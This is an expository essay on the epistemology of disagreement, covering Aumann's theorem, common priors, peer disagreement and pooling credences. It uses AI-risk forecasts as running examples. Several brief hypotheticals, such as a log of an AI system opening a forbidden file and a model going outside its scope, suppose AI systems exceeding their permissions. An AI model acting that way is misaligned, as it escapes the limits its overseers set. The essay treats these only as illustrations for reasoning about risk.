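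The researcher could be a skeptic whose research raised her estimate from 1/3 to 1/2, or an enthusiast whose research found nothing. Since the population is evenly split, the odds are 8 to 1 that she is an enthusiast who found nothing. Other people therefore think there is a 1/9 chance that they should raise their estimates by 1/6, so they raise them by 1/54. Skeptics move from 18/54 to 19/54 and enthusiasts from 27/54 to 28/54. Someone who has followed the researcher's career may know which of the two she is, and can adjust more accurately.

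| What the person knows | Skeptic | Enthusiast |
|---|---|---|
| only that the researcher is at 1/2 | 19/54 (35%) | 28/54 (52%) |
| that her research supported the claim | 1/2 (50%) | 2/3 (67%) |
| that her research found nothing | 1/3 (33%) | 1/2 (50%) |

Two skeptics can now be at 50% and 35% although they have the same prior, because one of them knows how the researcher reached her view. They can even make their credences public without closing the gap. People who hear that a well-informed onlooker is at 50% can't tell whether they are hearing from a skeptic who knows that the research supported the claim or an enthusiast who knows that it found nothing. The odds that it found nothing remain 8 to 1, and nobody moves. (An enthusiast who announced 67% would give the game away. The economist puts that down to how stylized the example is.)

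So the whole 15-point difference comes from an information gap, which stays open because people are uncertain about each other's priors. We therefore can't infer from a lasting public dispute that most of it comes from priors. The economist derives a rule for judging a group with unusual beliefs, such as effective altruists on AI. Under this rule, you move towards the group's view if you know that it owes more to research, and less to where its members started, than an outsider would guess from a quick look, and away from it if it owes less to research than that.

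### Assumptions that Aumann did not state

The inference from public disagreement to different priors has a longer history in economics. Stephen Morris presented it as an argument against assuming common priors: people with common priors could never publicly disagree, but apparently rational people do so all the time, so the assumption must miss something important about the world. Lederman replies in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* that the argument is invalid. Lederman's examples of public disagreement are scientists who have debated each other in print and in person for decades, and jurors who have sincerely argued over a verdict. They know one another's opinions as well as anyone could, yet they still disagree, and they don't seem irrational.

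According to Lederman, Aumann's proof uses four assumptions that his statement of the theorem leaves out. It must be common knowledge

- which prior the two people share;
- that both update on their evidence by conditionalization, the procedure Ana followed when she read the report;
- that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it;
- that both update only on things that are true.

The people must share a prior and reason well. They must also have no doubts about each other on these points, or about each other's doubts. Lederman builds a small model for each assumption to show what happens when people have such doubts.

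In one of them, two characters, Evens and Odds, consider whether a number from 1 to 6 is even. The number is actually 1. Evens gives the six numbers equal prior probability and learns only whether the number is 1 or 2, 3 or 4, or 5 or 6, so her credence that it is even is always 1/2. Odds learns only whether it is among the first three or the last three. He has the same prior as Evens and knows that the number is 1, 2 or 3, so his credence is 1/3. If the number had been 4, 5 or 6, he would have had a different prior, with 5 four times as likely as any other number, and his credence would still have been 1/3. Their credences are therefore the same in every state, 1/2 for Evens and 1/3 for Odds, which makes them common knowledge. They share a prior in the actual state and both reason perfectly, but Odds doesn't know that Evens knows they share it.

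For Leo and Ulrich, two other characters, it is common knowledge that they have the same prior and that both update correctly, but not which prior they have. It is also common knowledge that Leo is at 2/3 and Ulrich at 1/2. The economist counts people as having a common prior when it is common knowledge that their priors are the same, so his argument implies that Leo and Ulrich can't disagree. Since they do, the argument needs a small correction. It must also require common knowledge of which prior they share.

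These examples are rather artificial, as Lederman admits, because real people don't switch between two exact priors. They are more like a physicist who knows that her credence in the Big Bang is above 90% but couldn't say by how much. The model for the last assumption is more realistic. Its two agents, Yes and Maybe, share a prior of 1/2 in a claim. Yes is now certain of the claim, and would be certain even if it were false, while Maybe is still at 1/2. The claim happens to be true, so neither has a false belief, and each is fully aware of the other's credence. Maybe still doesn't become certain too, because for all Maybe knows, Yes is mistaken.

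For example, Ana is certain that she saw a log in which an AI system opened a forbidden file, and Ben thinks she may have misread it. They can discuss it all afternoon, with all their credences common knowledge, and still disagree, even though Ana is right and they started with the same priors.

Ben lacks information in the sense that the log would settle the matter for him. But he also lacks information about Ana, because he doesn't know whether she reads logs correctly. The same goes for Odds and for the skeptics who can't tell why somebody is at 50%. The economist's conclusion that information alone can't explain a lasting public disagreement therefore holds only when people's priors and reliability are already common knowledge. When they aren't, missing information can explain the whole disagreement, as long as some of that information is about the people involved.

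### When something is almost common knowledge

Another possible way out is to deny that people ever have common knowledge of each other's credences. Even if Ben acknowledges Ana's email, she may be slightly unsure whether he read it properly. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet therefore proposed a weaker notion, *common p-belief*. A fact is common p-belief between two people if both give it a probability of at least p, both give a probability of at least p to the claim that they both do, and so on without end. When p is 1, this is essentially common knowledge.

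Monderer and Samet proved that if two people have a common prior and their posteriors are common p-belief, those posteriors differ by at most 2(1−p). Neeman's *Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs* (1996) lowered this bound to 1−p and gave an example that reaches it, so it can't be lowered further in general. When p is 90%, the example has three states with prior probabilities of 1/11, 9/11 and 1/11. Ana can tell only whether the true state is the last one, and Ben can tell only whether it is the first. The true state is the middle one, so Ana is certain that it isn't the last, while Ben, who can't rule that out, is 90% confident that it isn't. Their credences are common 90%-belief and differ by exactly 10 points.

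Small doubts can therefore explain only small differences in probability. For Ana and Ben to stay at 40% and 10%, their credences could be common p-belief only for a p of 70% or less. The two computer scientists whom Field cites, at 99% and about zero, are 99 points apart, which would need a p of about 1% or less. People might well be unsure of the exact figures, but that doesn't help much. Pawlowitsch and colleagues have a similar bound for ranges of credences, with two error terms. Take a situation in which two people have told each other their ranges. The first error, δ, measures how badly either person may misjudge whether that situation has come about, and the second, ε, is the chance that a stated range is wrong even though it has. As long as the errors aren't too large (3δ + 2ε may not exceed 1), the gap between the ranges is at most

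$$\frac{2\delta+\varepsilon}{1+\delta}$$

If both errors are 5%, this comes to about 14 points. Someone above 50% and someone below 10% would be too far apart.

These bounds constrain disagreements about small probabilities much less, because they apply to probabilities and not to log-odds. In Neeman's example with p at 99%, Ana gives the last state a probability of 0% and Ben gives it 1%, and neither has any reason to move. A difference of one percentage point is tiny in absolute terms, but near zero it can represent a great deal of evidence, as it does between 1% and one in a million. The bound therefore constrains a dispute between someone at 90% and someone at 5%, but has almost no effect on one between someone at 1% and someone who thinks the whole idea is absurd.

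### How often people who argue about AI meet the conditions

Common knowledge of who is more worried is probably the easiest condition to meet. Aumann notes that an event becomes common knowledge between two people if both are present and see each other there, so what they say to each other on a debate stage should become common knowledge. People who have published replies to each other come close to having common knowledge of what they wrote.

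They also have to believe what they hear. One commenter in *What is a disagreement you have around AI safety* calls the theorem overrated because it needs unlimited "meta-trust", meaning you have to trust the other person, trust that they trust you, and so on. Such trust is hard to find in arguments about AI. Ben may suspect Ana quotes a high number to get people to take safety seriously, and Ana may suspect Ben quotes a low one because his employer sells AI. Even if both are sincere, these suspicions would keep their estimates from becoming common knowledge.

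Aumann granted that people who respect each other's opinions "nevertheless disagree heartily", and that one might take this as evidence against Harsanyi's case for common priors. He didn't find it conclusive, because such people may still attribute systematic biases to each other. The psychologist Amos Tversky had suggested to him that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or that doesn't fit what they already think. People on each side of the AI debate have said this about the other side.

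A common prior is probably the hardest condition to meet. People who have waited for buses for years come to have similar expectations about them, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to learn from, so people who started far apart have had little to bring them closer. The priors don't have to match exactly, because if they are close in a suitable sense, credences that are common knowledge must also be close. But people would struggle to say what their own prior for an AI catastrophe was, let alone have common knowledge of somebody else's.

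Lederman concludes that subjective Bayesians should regard the theorem as very rarely applicable, even among people who have common knowledge of their rationality and of the prior they share. That seems right for the probability of an AI catastrophe, where the full set of conditions may never hold. The theorem is more likely to apply to narrower questions. If Ana and Ben have tested systems together for years, each may know quite well what the other initially expects of a new system and how carefully the other reads a log. If Ben then hears that Ana sees a 40% chance that this system will go outside its scope, and he stays at 10%, he should ask both what she has read and why her number didn't change his.

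## The view that disagreement needs conflicting beliefs

Many philosophers think two people disagree when their attitudes to a claim conflict, whether or not anyone knows about the difference. This is close to the everyday notion, but philosophers have found it hard to say what counts as a conflict, and their answers have different implications for people who know less.

### Disagreeing without having met

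*Interworld Disagreement* distinguishes the state of disagreement from the activity of disagreeing, and the conflict view is about the state. People can engage in the activity without being in the state, as when two students who share a view argue opposite sides in a debating competition.

MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, gives an example in which people have different information. Two research groups, unaware of each other, are investigating the cause of an epidemic. The first concludes that the disease is likely to have spread to humans from birds. The second, which has looked at different evidence, concludes that this isn't likely and that the disease probably came from spores in the soil. Anyone who reads both reports will say that the groups disagree. MacFarlane expects the groups to accept this when they meet, and not to protest that their conclusions are compatible.

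If he is right, people can disagree even though each has evidence the other lacks and nothing is common knowledge between them.

### Two tests for a conflict

MacFarlane shows that two people don't necessarily disagree when one accepts a claim that the other rejects. If you say at 2 p.m. that Joe is sitting, and I deny at 3 p.m. that Joe is sitting, we may both be right. Similarly, someone who said in 2016 that there would be no AI catastrophe within ten years doesn't disagree with someone who says in 2026 that there will be one within ten years, because their forecasts cover different decades.

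MacFarlane therefore adds that the acceptance and the rejection can't both be accurate. He knows this test is still imperfect. Suppose Mary accepts at noon that the number of flies in the room is odd or even, and Tom rejects this at midnight. Tom has to be wrong, so they can't both be accurate, but they are talking about different times. MacFarlane keeps the test as a working account because he has nothing better.

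A second test is whether one person could hold both attitudes. Ferrari (2022), in *Disagreement and suspended judgement*, takes it from MacFarlane's later work, where it is called *doxastic noncotenability*. On this test, you and I disagree if I couldn't adopt your attitude while keeping mine without something going wrong among my own beliefs. Worsnip (2019), in *Disagreement as Interpersonal Incoherence*, defends a similar view, on which two people disagree in a wide sense if it would be incoherent for one person to hold both their attitudes.

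The two tests give different results in some of the cases that matter for AI risk:

| The two attitudes | Can't both be true | One person couldn't hold both |
|---|---|---|
| belief and disbelief | conflict | conflict |
| belief and suspended judgement | no conflict | conflict |
| belief and no attitude | no conflict | no conflict |
| 40% and 10% | test needs adapting | conflict |

### Suspending judgement and having no view

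Ferrari imagines three detectives who investigate separately whether Mike is a murderer. Brigitte concludes that he is, and Diana that he isn't. Sarah investigates just as carefully and suspends judgement. Brigitte and Diana disagree by either test. But Sarah has no belief about Mike's guilt that would have to be false if Brigitte or Diana were right, so by the first test she disagrees with neither.

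Ferrari thinks Sarah disagrees with both Brigitte and Diana. Brigitte would urge the jury to convict Mike, Diana would urge it to free him, and Sarah would say that the case isn't settled and that he should stay in custody while the investigation continues. Each of them would defend her position against the other two. According to Ferrari, Sarah has committed herself to neutrality, which means regarding both belief and disbelief as the wrong attitude and staying neutral until she learns something that undermines her reasons for it. Nobody could keep these commitments and Brigitte's at the same time.

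Someone who prefers the first test could reply that Sarah and Brigitte disagree about whether the evidence settles the case, rather than about Mike's guilt. Brigitte presumably thinks it does and Sarah thinks it doesn't, and they can't both be right. That seems to explain what they would argue about in front of the jury. But Ferrari wants to explain how they can disagree about Mike's guilt itself.

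Having no view on a claim is different from suspending judgement on it. Ferrari quotes an example from the philosopher Seth Yalcin, who has no view about where you parked your car. You do have a view, but he doesn't thereby disagree with you "in any interesting sense". Otherwise we would all disagree with car owners all over the world. Ferrari can accept this because, on his account, you have to consider a claim before you can suspend judgement on it. Eli, who was unaware that an AI system might go outside its scope, has no attitude that could conflict with Ana's.

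Two people might both answer "I don't know" when asked whether AI will cause a catastrophe, one because they have never thought about it and the other because they have read about it for years and concluded that nobody can tell. By Ferrari's test, the second person disagrees both with people who are sure it will happen and with people who are sure it won't, while the first disagrees with nobody. Ferrari also allows for weaker kinds of agnosticism with fewer commitments, so some people will fall in between. A person who knows little is more likely to have no view, and therefore to disagree with nobody, but one who has an opinion anyway can disagree with anyone.

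### Ana's 40% and Ben's 10%

A credence of 40% isn't true or false, so the first test doesn't apply to it directly. Palmira adapts the test by treating accuracy as closeness to the truth, measured by the *Brier score*. This is the square of the difference between a credence and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. If the system goes outside its scope, Ana scores 0.36 and Ben 0.81. If it doesn't, Ana scores 0.16 and Ben 0.01. Either way, one of them is closer to the truth, and Palmira counts this as a disagreement.

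Palmira also wants to say how much they disagree, and thinks the answer shouldn't depend on who turns out to be right. But the difference between their Brier scores is 0.45 if one is right and 0.15 if the other is. Taking the square root of each score before subtracting gives 0.3 either way (0.9 − 0.6 or 0.4 − 0.1). This is the difference between their credences, so unlike the difference in log-odds, it makes differences between small probabilities look trivial.

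The second test is easier to apply. Nobody can coherently assign both 40% and 10% to the same claim at the same time, so Ana and Ben disagree. But the same is true of 25% and 26%, so once people have precise credences, this test counts every difference as a disagreement, as tailcalled does. The conflict view is narrower only if it sets a minimum difference or considers only outright beliefs.

### When both credences fit the evidence

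It may still seem wrong to say that Ana's and Ben's credences conflict, because 40% is the right response to her evidence and 10% to his. One way to deny the conflict is to read each credence as a claim about that person's information. Ana would then mean "40%, given what I know" and Ben "10%, given what I know", and both would be right. MacFarlane calls this kind of view *contextualism*. He compares it to one person saying "My name is John" and another saying "My name is not John", which is not a disagreement.

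His objection is that people don't talk about likelihood this way. Suppose I say that the thieves are likely to be in Mexico by now, and you reply that it isn't likely, because you just heard they were seen heading north towards Oregon. You can grant that it was probable given what I knew and still contradict me, and it would be natural for me to take back what I said. If I had only been talking about my own information, I would have nothing to take back. A contextualist could say that "likely" refers to what everyone in the conversation collectively knows. But the two groups studying the epidemic still seem to disagree, even though they aren't in a conversation.

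The objection also seems right about Ana and Ben, whose credences about what the AI system will do would lead to different decisions. Suppose extra monitoring during the test is worth its cost only if the system has more than a 25% chance of going outside its scope. Ana would recommend the monitoring and Ben would recommend against it. Ben's advice is reasonable given what he knows, but the company still can't follow both recommendations.

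Ferrari separates how someone came to have an attitude from what the attitude commits them to, and only the commitments matter for whether two attitudes conflict. Ana can consider Ben's 10% incorrect without blaming him for it. Ana and Ben would both say 40% given the report and 10% without it, so their conflict is about the system, not about what the report shows. Ana and Cara do differ on what the report shows, because Cara says 10% even given the report.

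In *Persistent disagreement*, Elgin calls some disagreements "epistemologically benign". Sue dimly remembers a poem by Longfellow and believes that the American Revolution began on April 18, 1775. Sam has studied the history and believes that it began on April 19. One of them is wrong, and it is easy to find out which. Elgin still calls this a disagreement, though not one that should worry Sam. Ana and Ben's case is similar, except that neither has made a mistake.

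### Why philosophers study people with equal evidence

Philosophers have written most about *peer disagreement*, which is disagreement between people with about the same abilities and evidence. They assume equal evidence to isolate a puzzle, but a reader could easily get the mistaken impression that people with different evidence don't really disagree.

The standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from David Christensen, is about splitting a restaurant bill. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic look at the same bill. One works out that everyone owes $43, and the other gets $45. Neither can explain the difference by saying the other hasn't seen the bill, so each has to consider that they may have made the mistake. If one of them had seen only half the bill, the missing information would explain the difference.

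Defenders of the *Equal Weight View* think that peers should give each other's opinions as much weight as their own. Two peers at 70% and 30% would normally both move to 50%. Defenders of the *Steadfast View* think it can be reasonable for both to stay where they are. Peter van Inwagen, for example, has argued that a person may have an insight they can't communicate, which would leave an information gap that discussion couldn't close. Richard Feldman replies with a case in which two people with equally good eyesight look out of the same window. One seems to see the dean on the lawn, and the other seems to see nobody there. Each has an experience the other can't have, but Feldman thinks both should become much less confident, because private evidence doesn't favour either side when both have some.

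Priest (2015), in *Inferior Disagreement*, argues that a better-informed person often can't dismiss the other's opinion, and can do so only if the missing evidence explains why their opinions differ. She borrows an example of justified dismissal from Richard Fumerton. He believes that a department meeting is on Friday afternoon, while his colleague Diane believes it is early on Thursday morning. He knows that somebody gave her the wrong time as a practical joke, and that she would change her mind if she knew this too, so her opinion gives him no reason to doubt his own.

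Priest contrasts this with two equally able hockey recruiters, Dixon and Spade, who disagree about which of two players should get a scholarship. Dixon has watched all eight of the team's games and Spade has watched seven. Nothing unusual happened in the game Spade missed, so it can't explain their disagreement. Dixon has more evidence, but he should still lower his confidence and look at the evidence again. Priest's argument requires Spade to be competent, meaning more often right than wrong about such things.

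We can apply her rule to Ana and Ben using likelihood ratios. Ana knows that the report would take Ben from 10% to 40%, multiplying his odds by six. The report therefore explains their whole difference, and she can set his opinion aside. But if Ben were at 1% and interpreted the report as she did, his odds would only go from 1:99 to 6:99, a little under 6%. Ana would then have to ask why he was so confident to begin with, and whether he knew something she didn't.

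The same rule applies to a safety researcher who dismisses a skeptic for not having read the literature. The skeptic may well have read less, but the researcher also needs some reason to think that reading more would change the skeptic's mind. Often it isn't clear who is better informed, since one person may know a lot about how the systems work and the other about how past technologies turned out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests treating such cases like peer disagreement, and compares them to two people whose weights you can't tell apart by looking. They are unlikely to weigh exactly the same, but you would act as if they did in any decision that depends on who is heavier.

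### Whether evidence allows only one answer

Ana and Cara have read the same report and agree about how strong it is, but Ana is at 40% and Cara at 10%. If the report is all the relevant evidence either of them has, whether one of them must have made a mistake depends on whether the *Uniqueness Thesis* is true. It says that a body of evidence supports at most one rational attitude to a claim.

If Uniqueness is true and applies to exact credences, then Ana and Cara can't both be rational. Rational people with the same evidence would have the same credence, which is what a common prior requires. Uniqueness doesn't rule out that Ana and Ben are both rational, because they have different evidence. So even someone who accepts Uniqueness can't conclude that one of two survey respondents has reasoned badly just because they gave different probabilities.

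Philosophers who deny Uniqueness are called permissivists. They think that Ana and Cara may both be rational, and some use this to defend the Steadfast View. If the evidence permits more than one answer, learning that somebody has reached a different one needn't be a sign that you have gone wrong. But this doesn't make other people's opinions irrelevant. Priest points out that even if two people could both be rational, perhaps only one of them is, or one is more rational than the other.

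A weaker form of Uniqueness covers only belief, disbelief and suspended judgement. It could be true even if the evidence allowed more than one exact probability. Two people at 40% and 45% might both be suspending judgement, and that might be the only rational attitude for them.

By the second test, Ana and Cara disagree even if the permissivists are right to deny Uniqueness, because one person couldn't hold both a 40% and a 10% credence. Uniqueness matters for whether someone is at fault.

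### When people mean different things

People who give different numbers don't always have conflicting beliefs, because the numbers may be for different events. Philosophers call an argument that arises only from a difference in meaning a *verbal dispute*. David Chalmers's rough test for one is to ask whether people would still disagree if they agreed on what the key word meant. People who agreed on the meaning of "planet" would probably agree on whether Pluto is one. But agreeing on the meaning of "killed" wouldn't settle whether Oswald killed Kennedy.

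People can seem to disagree about AI risk when they only use the word "doom" differently. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance that most humans would die within ten years of the creation of powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity would have irreversibly damaged its future in that time at 46%. If two people who shared all of Christiano's views were asked for their probability of doom, one might take it to mean the first event and say 20%, while the other might take it to mean the second and say 46%. Their answers would differ by 26 points, but they would disagree at most about how to use the word.

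Chalmers suggests banning the disputed word and seeing whether any disagreement remains. If these two people have to describe the events without saying "doom", they will find they give each event the same probability. The method can also uncover a disagreement that a shared word had hidden. If one person uses "doom" to mean most humans dying, another uses it to mean humanity irreversibly damaging its future, and both put it at 20%, a survey will show them agreeing. But if the first person shares Christiano's views, that person puts the second event at 46%, 26 points higher than the other person does.

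Cohnitz (2020) explains in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a merely verbal dispute would be to declare it over. That isn't always possible, because the choice of word sometimes has consequences. In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers allows that what a term ought to cover can be a serious practical question. If a law required companies to stop a project when the chance of a "catastrophe" passed 1%, it would matter a great deal what counted as a catastrophe.

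Whether Ana and Ben disagree is partly a question about what "disagree" means. Without using that word, the commenter on LessWrong and a critic can both accept that Ana and Ben have different credences, that Ben hasn't seen the report, and that he would move to 40% if he read it. They might then differ only over which of these facts matters for a given purpose.

### Is it possible to count conflicts?

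The main objection to the conflict view is that it makes disagreement hard to count. Survey respondents usually give probabilities, so a researcher counting conflicting beliefs has to decide which probabilities amount to belief. Some philosophers accept what Richard Foley called the *Lockean Thesis*, that to believe something is to have a credence in it above a certain threshold, but they don't agree on the threshold.

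Imagine five people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2%, 10%, 40%, 55% and 90%. They form ten pairs, and the number of pairs that disagree depends on the rule:

| Rule | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| any difference in credence | 10 |
| belief above 50%, disbelief below it | 6 |
| belief from 80%, disbelief up to 20%; only belief against disbelief counts | 2 |
| the same thresholds, but suspended judgement also conflicts with both | 8 |

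Another odd result of the second rule is that it counts the people at 40% and 55% as disagreeing, but not the people at 2% and 40%, who are more than twice as far apart.

Palmira responds to a related problem by saying that how large a difference must be to count as a real disagreement is partly a matter of stipulation. A researcher can therefore choose a threshold, state it, and show how the result changes with other thresholds. It is also hard to count the tall people in a town, because nobody has fixed exactly how tall a tall person must be, but that doesn't show that we are wrong about what "tall" means. The objection is a reason not to use the conflict view as the only measure of disagreement in a survey, but it is a weak reason to reject the view as an account of what disagreement is.

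Researchers could also ask about attitudes directly. A respondent could say whether they believe there will be a catastrophe, believe there won't be, have thought about it without making up their mind, or have never thought about it. Researchers then wouldn't have to infer beliefs from numbers, and they could distinguish people who suspend judgement from people who have no view. But they still couldn't distinguish Ben from Cara, since both would probably say they believe the system will stay within its scope.

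## Whether sharing information resolves a disagreement

Sending the report to Ben and Cara would show how they differ, because only Ben would change his estimate. Once his estimate is 40%, the same as Ana's, has the report resolved a disagreement between him and Ana, or had they never disagreed?

If a disagreement is a difference that remains after both sides have shared their evidence and arguments, Ana and Ben never disagreed. The best argument for this view is that both would always have said 40% given the report and 10% without it. Ben moved from 10% to 40% when he read the report, but those two conditional answers stayed the same. Afterwards he would probably say "I hadn't seen that" rather than "you've persuaded me", since Ana hadn't argued for anything.

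On this view, though, sharing information can't resolve a disagreement. It can only show whether there was one, because only the difference that remains after sharing counts as disagreement. The same is true of arguments, since the definition has people share those too. If Ana argues with Ben for ten years and finally persuades him, the view implies that they never disagreed. That is much harder to accept than the claim about the unread report. Someone who holds the view could avoid this implication by having people share only their evidence, but would then need to say whether an argument counts as evidence.

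### Pooling two people's evidence

So far only Ana has had information to share. Suppose Ben hasn't seen her report but has read the logs of some earlier trials and found a pattern that is three times as likely if the system will go outside its scope as if it won't. His odds go from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. Ana is at 40%, and the two pieces of evidence are independent. What probability should they each reach once they have seen each other's evidence?

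We might expect them to meet somewhere in the middle, perhaps at the average of 32.5%. But both pieces of evidence count in favour of the same claim, so both ratios multiply the odds they started with:

$$\frac{1}{9}\times 6\times 3=\frac{18}{9}$$

These are odds of 2:1, or 67%, which is higher than either person's earlier credence. In log-odds, they started at −3.2 bits, Ana's report adds 2.6 and Ben's logs add 1.6, for a total of +1.0. Combining several people's evidence into one credence is called *pooling*. Averaging their credences would instead lower Ana's because Ben's is only 25%, even though his logs give her a second reason to worry.

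If we know where they started and that their evidence is independent, we can pool it from their credences alone, by multiplying their odds and dividing by the prior odds:

$$\frac{(6/9)\times(3/9)}{1/9}=2$$

The pooled credence depends on the prior. If both experts had started at 50% (odds of 1:1), then credences of 40% and 25% would mean that each had found reassuring evidence, and their pooled odds would be 2:9, or about 18%. So an analyst who knows only that two experts are at 40% and 25% can't tell whether the pooled credence should be above both numbers or below both.

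Averaging makes more sense when people have the same evidence and make separate mistakes in interpreting it, like the two friends with the restaurant bill. Neither friend has evidence that the other lacks.

### Sharing credences without the evidence

Ana and Ben could both reach 67% without exchanging documents. If Ana says 40%, Ben can infer that her evidence has a ratio of 6 and combine it with his own. When he then says 67%, she can infer that his evidence has a ratio of 3.

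Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, give an everyday example. John and Mary hear a noise, look out of different windows and see the same car speeding away. John thinks it was an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. They tell each other how likely they think various features of the car are, with or without giving their reasons. If Mary thinks that John would agree with her given the same information, she can infer from his opinion that he saw something she didn't. She has no good reason to give her own glimpse more weight just because it was hers. If John is nearsighted, both of them should give his glimpse less weight.

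Resolving a disagreement sometimes takes several rounds of sharing information. In the earlier example, a four-sided die has landed on 1. Ana knows that the number is low, and Ben knows that it isn't a 4. Ana's credence that it is a 1 or a 4 is 1/2, and Ben's is 1/3. They already know each other's credences, but now they take turns announcing them.

Ana says 1/2. Ben learns nothing, because she would have said that whatever the number was. Ben says 1/3, which makes it public that the number isn't a 4. Ana already knew this, so she says 1/2 again. This time Ben learns something, because if the number had been a 3, Ana would now have ruled out the 4 and said 0. That leaves Ben with 1 and 2, so he says 1/2 as well.

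In general, a listener keeps only those states in which the speaker would have said what they did. If B(ω) is Ben's cell in state ω and a(ω) is the credence Ana would announce there, his new cell is

$$B'(\omega)=B(\omega)\cap\{\omega' : a(\omega')=a(\omega)\}$$

*We Can't Disagree Forever* showed that this process always ends in agreement, given a common prior and finitely many cells. For any number of steps, the paper also has an example in which two people repeat the same two conflicting credences until the last step, when they suddenly agree.

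Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis later proved, in *Rational Dialogues* (2023), that any finite list of credences, stated in turn, could begin a conversation between two perfectly rational people with a common prior, provided that once either says 0% or 100%, the other agrees from then on. In one of their examples, both people say 1/4 twice and then both say 3/4. Each repetition rules out some states in which the speaker would by then have been certain, as Ana's second "1/2" did.

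If two researchers spend an evening repeating their estimates of 40% and 10% to each other, we therefore can't conclude from that alone that neither is learning anything. But the proof shows only that such learning is possible. It works by choosing a prior and an information structure to fit the list of estimates, and most of the resulting structures are nothing like a real conversation about AI.

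### When people agree and still lack information

Now suppose Ana and Ben each flip a fair coin where the other can't see it, and ask whether the two coins match. Ana sees heads, so she thinks there is a 50% chance that Ben's coin matches hers. She would have thought the same if she had seen tails. Ben is at 50% for the same reason. Both estimates are common knowledge before anyone speaks, so they could keep announcing 50% forever without learning anything. But if each said "heads", they would both know that the coins match.

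Ana and Ben don't disagree here under any of the four definitions, even though each has the information the other needs. They have the same credence, they know it, and they would still have the same credence after sharing what they saw.

*Agreeing to agree* describes two firms, each of which knows only whether it is making a profit itself, and asks whether both are in the same position. The paper also points out that if it is common knowledge that two people share a credence somewhere between 0% and 100%, it must also be common knowledge that neither of them knows the answer. They may still be able to find it by discussing what they have seen instead of how likely they think the claim is.

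This could easily happen with AI. One engineer knows that a new model will have access to a server, and another knows that the server's access controls don't work. Neither fact is alarming without the other, so the engineers may agree that the chance of an incident is 2%.

According to *We Can't Disagree Forever*, exchanging credences almost always leads to the same result as exchanging evidence, in the sense that the exceptions have probability zero. We can see why by making the coins slightly unfair. If each lands heads 51% of the time, someone who has seen heads puts the chance of a match at 51%, and someone who has seen tails puts it at 49%. Announcing the credence then reveals how their coin landed. But someone who rounds to the nearest ten would say 50% in both cases, and nobody estimates the probability of an AI catastrophe precisely enough for us to infer their evidence from the last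 digit.

People can also learn something from finding out that they agree. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on LessWrong describes a coin that has a 90% bias towards either heads or tails, each equally likely. Someone flips it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one of the flips, chosen at random, and don't know which one the other saw. Both see heads, so both are 90% sure that the coin favours heads. When Abigail says so, Benjamin becomes 94% sure, because she may have seen the flip that he didn't. If they then told each other which flip they saw, they would both end up 90% sure if it was the same one and about 99% sure if it wasn't.

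Two safety researchers who are both at 40% are in a similar position. If they started at 10% and both read Ana's report, their pooled credence is still 40%. If each instead read a different report, independent of the other and equally strong, their pooled credence is 80%.

### How long the conversation would take

Aaronson found that if people have a common prior and can reach agreement just by announcing their credences, the time this would take doesn't explain why they fail to agree. He had guessed that it did when he began working on the problem.

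He asks how many messages two people need before their credences are within ε of each other with a probability of at least 1−δ. The answer is at most

$$\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon^{2}}$$

no matter how much each of them knows. To see why, take a person's credence in each state, square it, and average the squares over all the states, weighted by the common prior. This average can't fall when the person learns something, and it can't exceed 1. Write a for Ana's credence when she speaks and b for Ben's once he has heard her. Because Ben then knows what she announced and has his own information too, his average is higher than hers by exactly the average squared gap between them:

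$$E[b^2]-E[a^2]=E[(b-a)^2]$$

While there is more than a δ chance that the gap is larger than ε, the right-hand side is more than δε². Each message sent under that condition therefore adds more than δε² to a number that can't go above 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

For a 75% chance of agreement within 25 percentage points, the bound is 64 messages, or about one a minute for an hour. Aaronson says that if any two people could do that well on global warming after an hour's conversation, the world would be a remarkably different place. Instead of stating exact numbers, the two people can just say whether their credence is higher than, lower than or about the same as that of an onlooker who has heard the whole conversation, although the bound he proves for this version is 3,072 times as large.

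The result holds only if the two people have a common prior, are honest, and each know how the other's credence depends on what that person has seen. The 75% is also a probability according to their shared prior, so the theorem shows only that both people will start the conversation expecting to end up close together. They may need far longer if the truth is something both considered extremely unlikely, and an AI catastrophe could be such a case. Aaronson shows that people with limited computing power could convincingly imitate ideal reasoners, but the computation they must do between messages grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is already about 262,000 in the 64-message example. He accepts that his procedure isn't practical.

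Real arguments also look quite different from these conversations. Hanson (2002), in *Disagreement is unpredictable*, shows that people with a common prior can't publicly predict the direction in which the other will next disagree with them. In Aaronson's example, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice replies that she thinks it is 90%. If they meet the conditions, Alice should expect Bob's next number to be 90% on average, whereas in a real argument we would expect him to go up to 10% or 15% out of politeness.

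We can check this with Ana and Ben. Suppose that logs like Ben's show the worrying pattern for 60% of the systems that will go outside their scope and 20% of those that won't, which gives his ratio of 3. If the pattern is missing, the ratio is 40 to 80, or 1/2. Ana, whose estimate is 40%, doesn't know what Ben found. She thinks there is a 36% chance that he saw the pattern and will say 67% after hearing her number, and a 64% chance that he didn't and will say 25%. Her expected value for his next number is 0.36 × 67% + 0.64 × 25%, which is 40%.

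Anyone who has watched a debate about AI risk can predict that the more worried speaker will still be more worried in the next round. So the speakers aren't responding to each other's credences as the theory says they should. They may not share a prior, they may not trust each other, or the reasoning may be too hard. The reviewer on LessWrong describes hearing that someone has a credence of 70%, trying to work out what evidence they must have seen, and failing. People who can't infer each other's evidence this way have to share it directly.

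### When the same report moves people apart

Sharing evidence can also create a difference. Dora, who has watched a hundred runs, is at 10%, as Ana was before reading the report. Dora now reads it too. In her experience, companies that get a report like this tighten their controls before the test, so she thinks evaluators write such reports on 20% of the systems that go outside their scope and on 40% of those that don't. Her likelihood ratio is therefore 1/2, which lowers her odds from 1:9 to 1:18. She ends up at 5%, while Ana is at 40%.

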